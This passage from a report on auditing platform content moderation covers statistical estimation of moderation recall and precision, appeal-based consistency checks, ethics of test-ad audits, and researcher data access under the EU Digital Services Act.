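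Suppose reviewers carefully label a random sample of 5,000 passed posts and find five violations. The estimate is then

misses = 999,000 × 5 ÷ 5,000 = 999

recall = 910 ÷ (910 + 999) = 48%

Five violations are too few to estimate recall precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for the violation rate among passed posts is about 0.03% to 0.23%, which corresponds to roughly 320 to 2,330 missed violations. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 28% to 74%.

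Recall could be imperfect even if the sample contained no violations. In the example, finding none among 5,000 posts would still be compatible with a recall of 55%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns against inferring perfect recall from such a result in document searches for lawsuits, where a small sample of the unretrieved documents may happen to contain nothing relevant.

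A larger random sample would solve the problem, but it would require labeling a very large number of posts. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* calculates that when one post in 1,000 is a violation, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its true value takes about 96,000 labels.

#### Sampling by classifier score

The platform can get more from 5,000 labels by looking harder where violations are likely. It ranks the passed posts by classifier score, then has people label 1,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring posts and 4,000 of the rest. Suppose they find these violations:

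| Passed posts | Number | Labelled | Violations found | Posts that each labelled post represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| All others | 979,000 | 4,000 | 0 | about 245 | 0 |

The reweighting is essential because the platform deliberately oversampled suspicious posts, so each violation in the first group represents only 20 posts. Without it, the 40 violations found in the sample of 5,000 would imply nearly 8,000 misses among all 999,000 posts.

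The estimated recall is 910 ÷ (910 + 800), or 53%. A 95% interval that allows for violations the sample missed in the second group runs from about 36% to 61%. This is little more than half as wide as the interval from the random sample, which used the same number of labels. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring posts, because finding no violations in 4,000 of them is still consistent with about 900 misses among the 979,000.

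The classifier only helps choose which posts people read, and people decide whether those posts break the rules. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every post has some chance of being selected.

The number of labels this method saves depends on the classifier and the content. In a simulation in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, the best versions of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. In the paper's study of six Reddit communities, the method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels.

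At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found six to eleven times as many violations in samples of the same size when they used classifier scores as well as view counts to choose posts. In their simulation, relying moderately on scores made the interval 46% narrower. Relying on them very heavily made it almost three times as wide as moderate reliance did, because a few low-scoring posts then had enormous weights.

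#### When the labels are wrong

Labelling mistakes distort estimates of recall as well as prevalence. If a reviewer wrongly marks one innocent post in 1,000 as a violation, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about five false violations alongside the five real ones. This doubles the estimated number of misses and lowers the estimated recall from 48% to 31%.

Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction:

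true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the share of innocent posts that the reviewer wrongly marks, and r is the share of real violations that the reviewer recognises. If the measured rate is 0.20%, f is 0.10% and r is 90%, the true rate is about 0.11%. But if f is 0.15%, the true rate is only about 0.06%, so the correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. Since a sample contains few apparent violations, the platform can have experts recheck all of them. The experts would also need to check some of the posts marked as innocent, to estimate r.

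#### Which content should count?

The platform also has to decide what the recall figure covers, because EU law leaves this open. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* identifies two reasonable choices: all visible content, or only content that users have reported. It also distinguishes content that is illegal from content that breaks the platform's own terms. A platform could therefore publish four different recall figures that are all correct.

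Its Reddit study looked at personal attacks among all visible comments. Estimated recall was 10% in the politics community and 84% in a legal-advice community. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers could not read the removed comments and assumed they were all personal attacks. The legal-advice moderators also remove many comments for being off topic, so their true recall for personal attacks could be much lower.

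### Using appeals and user reports

Reviewers who label samples usually share the platform's training and guidelines, so they may repeat its mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) proposes a check that uses existing records and needs no sample. All three authors work at Meta. The paper is purely theoretical, and the method has not been tried on any platform's data.

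When a platform restores a post on appeal, it concedes that the removal was wrong. The number of successful appeals is therefore a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, which may be much higher because not everyone appeals.

Suppose a platform announces in advance that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes 1,000,000 posts and later restores 47,000 of them on appeal:

47,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4.7%

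The platform has missed its target, whether or not the other 953,000 removals were correct. It may have restored some posts as a goodwill gesture, but the conclusion holds unless those posts make up more than 36% of the 47,000 restored. Nobody has to wait for the last appeal to reach this conclusion, because the platform exceeds its limit once it has restored more than 30,000 posts.

The method assumes that the restored posts are all different and all come from the same million removals. It also assumes that the second reviewer had the same evidence as the first and applied the same version of the rules just as strictly. Finally, it assumes that the platform set its target for that group of removals beforehand.

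Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely cause of a false alarm. A platform's list of restored posts might include some that it removed in an earlier month, or thousands that it restored at once after a faulty filter removed them. Finding such a mismatch would still be useful, because it would mean the platform can't say exactly which removals its published precision covers.

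User reports give a similar limit for recall. If a platform leaves a post up and then removes it after a report, without new evidence or a change in the rules, it concedes a miss. With 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 conceded misses, the highest possible recall is

1,000,000 ÷ (1,000,000 + 140,000) = 88%

This assumes that every removal was correct. Any mistaken removals would make true recall lower, so a target of 95% is out of reach. The limit holds only if the million includes every removal of that kind of violation. If a separate team removed another 2,000,000 violating posts, the limit would rise to almost 96%.

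The researchers also warn against comparing the number of successful appeals with the platform's own audit's upper limit for wrongful removals. Suppose wrongful removals rise from 20,000 to 100,000. If the audit is accurate, its upper limit will rise too, perhaps to 110,000. At most 100,000 appeals can succeed, so they will stay below the limit even though wrongful removals have increased fivefold. Successful appeals above the limit would mean that the audit or one of the assumptions was wrong, but the comparison can't show whether moderation has become worse.

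The basic check can detect bad enforcement but can't confirm that enforcement is good. A low number of successful appeals might mean the platform made few mistakes, few people appealed, or the appeals staff misapplied the rule the same way the classifier did. A platform could also avoid being flagged by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a clean result as "no contradiction detected" rather than as a pass.

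There are enough records to try measuring enforcement fidelity. According to European Commission figures, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. But EU law requires platforms to report past accuracy, not to commit to a target, so there is no target to compare those reversals with. A platform could even define accuracy as the share of its decisions not overturned on appeal, and then improve the figure by rejecting more appeals.

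To close this gap, the paper proposes that platforms publish a target in advance, along with the number of removals, successful appeals and conceded misses. A platform might choose a target so generous that it could never miss. The paper suggests requiring it to publish the target it uses internally, though outsiders would have difficulty verifying that. Meta already has the records to test the method. Until it or another platform does, outsiders will not know whether successful appeals ever exceed a realistic target.

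### Ethics and platform rules

Researchers who submit a violating test ad deliberately break the platform's terms of service. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that they broke Twitch's terms, and cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US court case, as legal protection for such research. The case gives no protection in other countries, and a platform can still close the researchers' accounts. Twitch repeatedly banned the team's chatbots, so they had to create 30 developer accounts.

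The researchers chose Twitch partly because they could set up closed channels where only they would see the messages. Of the 43 largest platforms for user-generated content, they found that only Reddit also met their requirements. Researchers who test ads rely on cancelling them before they run, and a scheduling error could show voters a death threat. A distant start date, a tiny budget and a second person to confirm each cancellation would reduce that risk.

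Matias and colleagues decided not to submit ads that broke the political rules, partly because US law bars non-profit universities like theirs from campaigning for candidates. Testers could also have lost their accounts for submitting such ads, members of the public might have seen them, and the companies might have blamed individual moderators, whose jobs are often insecure. The team could let its ads run because they were harmless, but using only harmless ads meant the study could measure only wrongful rejections.

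The university's ethics board decided the study was outside its remit because the findings applied to two companies at one point in time. The researchers followed the usual standards anyway, including getting consent from the testers. People who label hateful material also need protection. Tonneau and colleagues warned their 36 annotators about the content and let them withdraw at any time.

Researchers should report their findings to the platform before publishing, as Shukla and colleagues did, so that it can fix the problem. An auditor can hold back half of the texts for a later round, to check that the platform hasn't just learned to recognise the first half.

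### Access to real content

Test ads can't replace samples of real content, which outsiders can collect only if a platform grants access or they find another way to observe the content. Even with Twitter's open access in 2022, Tonneau and colleagues could not observe anything Twitter removed in the roughly ten minutes before collection. They searched for severe hate speech from that period and found explicit violations still online, so Twitter probably hadn't removed most of it immediately.

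*Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) used a small sample of ads collected independently during Brazil's 2018 election. Many of the political ads were missing from Facebook's public library, mainly because the advertisers had not declared them as political. An audit based only on the library would have missed those ads. A small independent sample can reveal such gaps, but it can't measure their size across the platform.

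The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers studying risks to society a right to request data from the largest platforms. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes application forms that are hard to find, narrow eligibility rules, and slow or vague replies. The European Commission's proceedings against X covered the company's failure to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency obligations.

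Tessa and colleagues propose using this right to check the records that platforms file in the EU's public database. Researchers would obtain content that a platform had moderated, work out what each record should contain, and compare this with what the platform filed. This could expose false or missing records. It would not find violations that the platform passed, because the comparison starts from moderated content.

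To measure those misses, researchers need a random sample of passed content, including ads that received no complaints. Classifier scores and decision logs would help them find the cause of each miss.

Commercial moderation services like those Hartmann and colleagues tested are easier to study because anyone can query them. But even a thorough test of a service doesn't show what the websites using it end up removing.

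No single design covers everything, so the choice depends on the question:

| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Does the first check catch clear violations without blocking permitted ads? | Test ads and permitted look-alikes, labelled by experts |
| Is enforcement weaker in one language? | Matched ads by native speakers, submitted in random order |
| Does the same ad always get the same decision? | Identical copies from comparable accounts |
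| Which words or images change a classifier's score? | Pairs that differ in one feature, sent directly to the classifier |
| How much violating content stays online? | A random sample of public posts, checked again later |
| What share of all violations does the platform catch? | Expert labels on removed content and on a reweighted sample of passed content |
| Has the platform missed its own target? | Counts of successful appeals and conceded misses |
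| Did software or a person make the mistake? | The platform's log for each decision |
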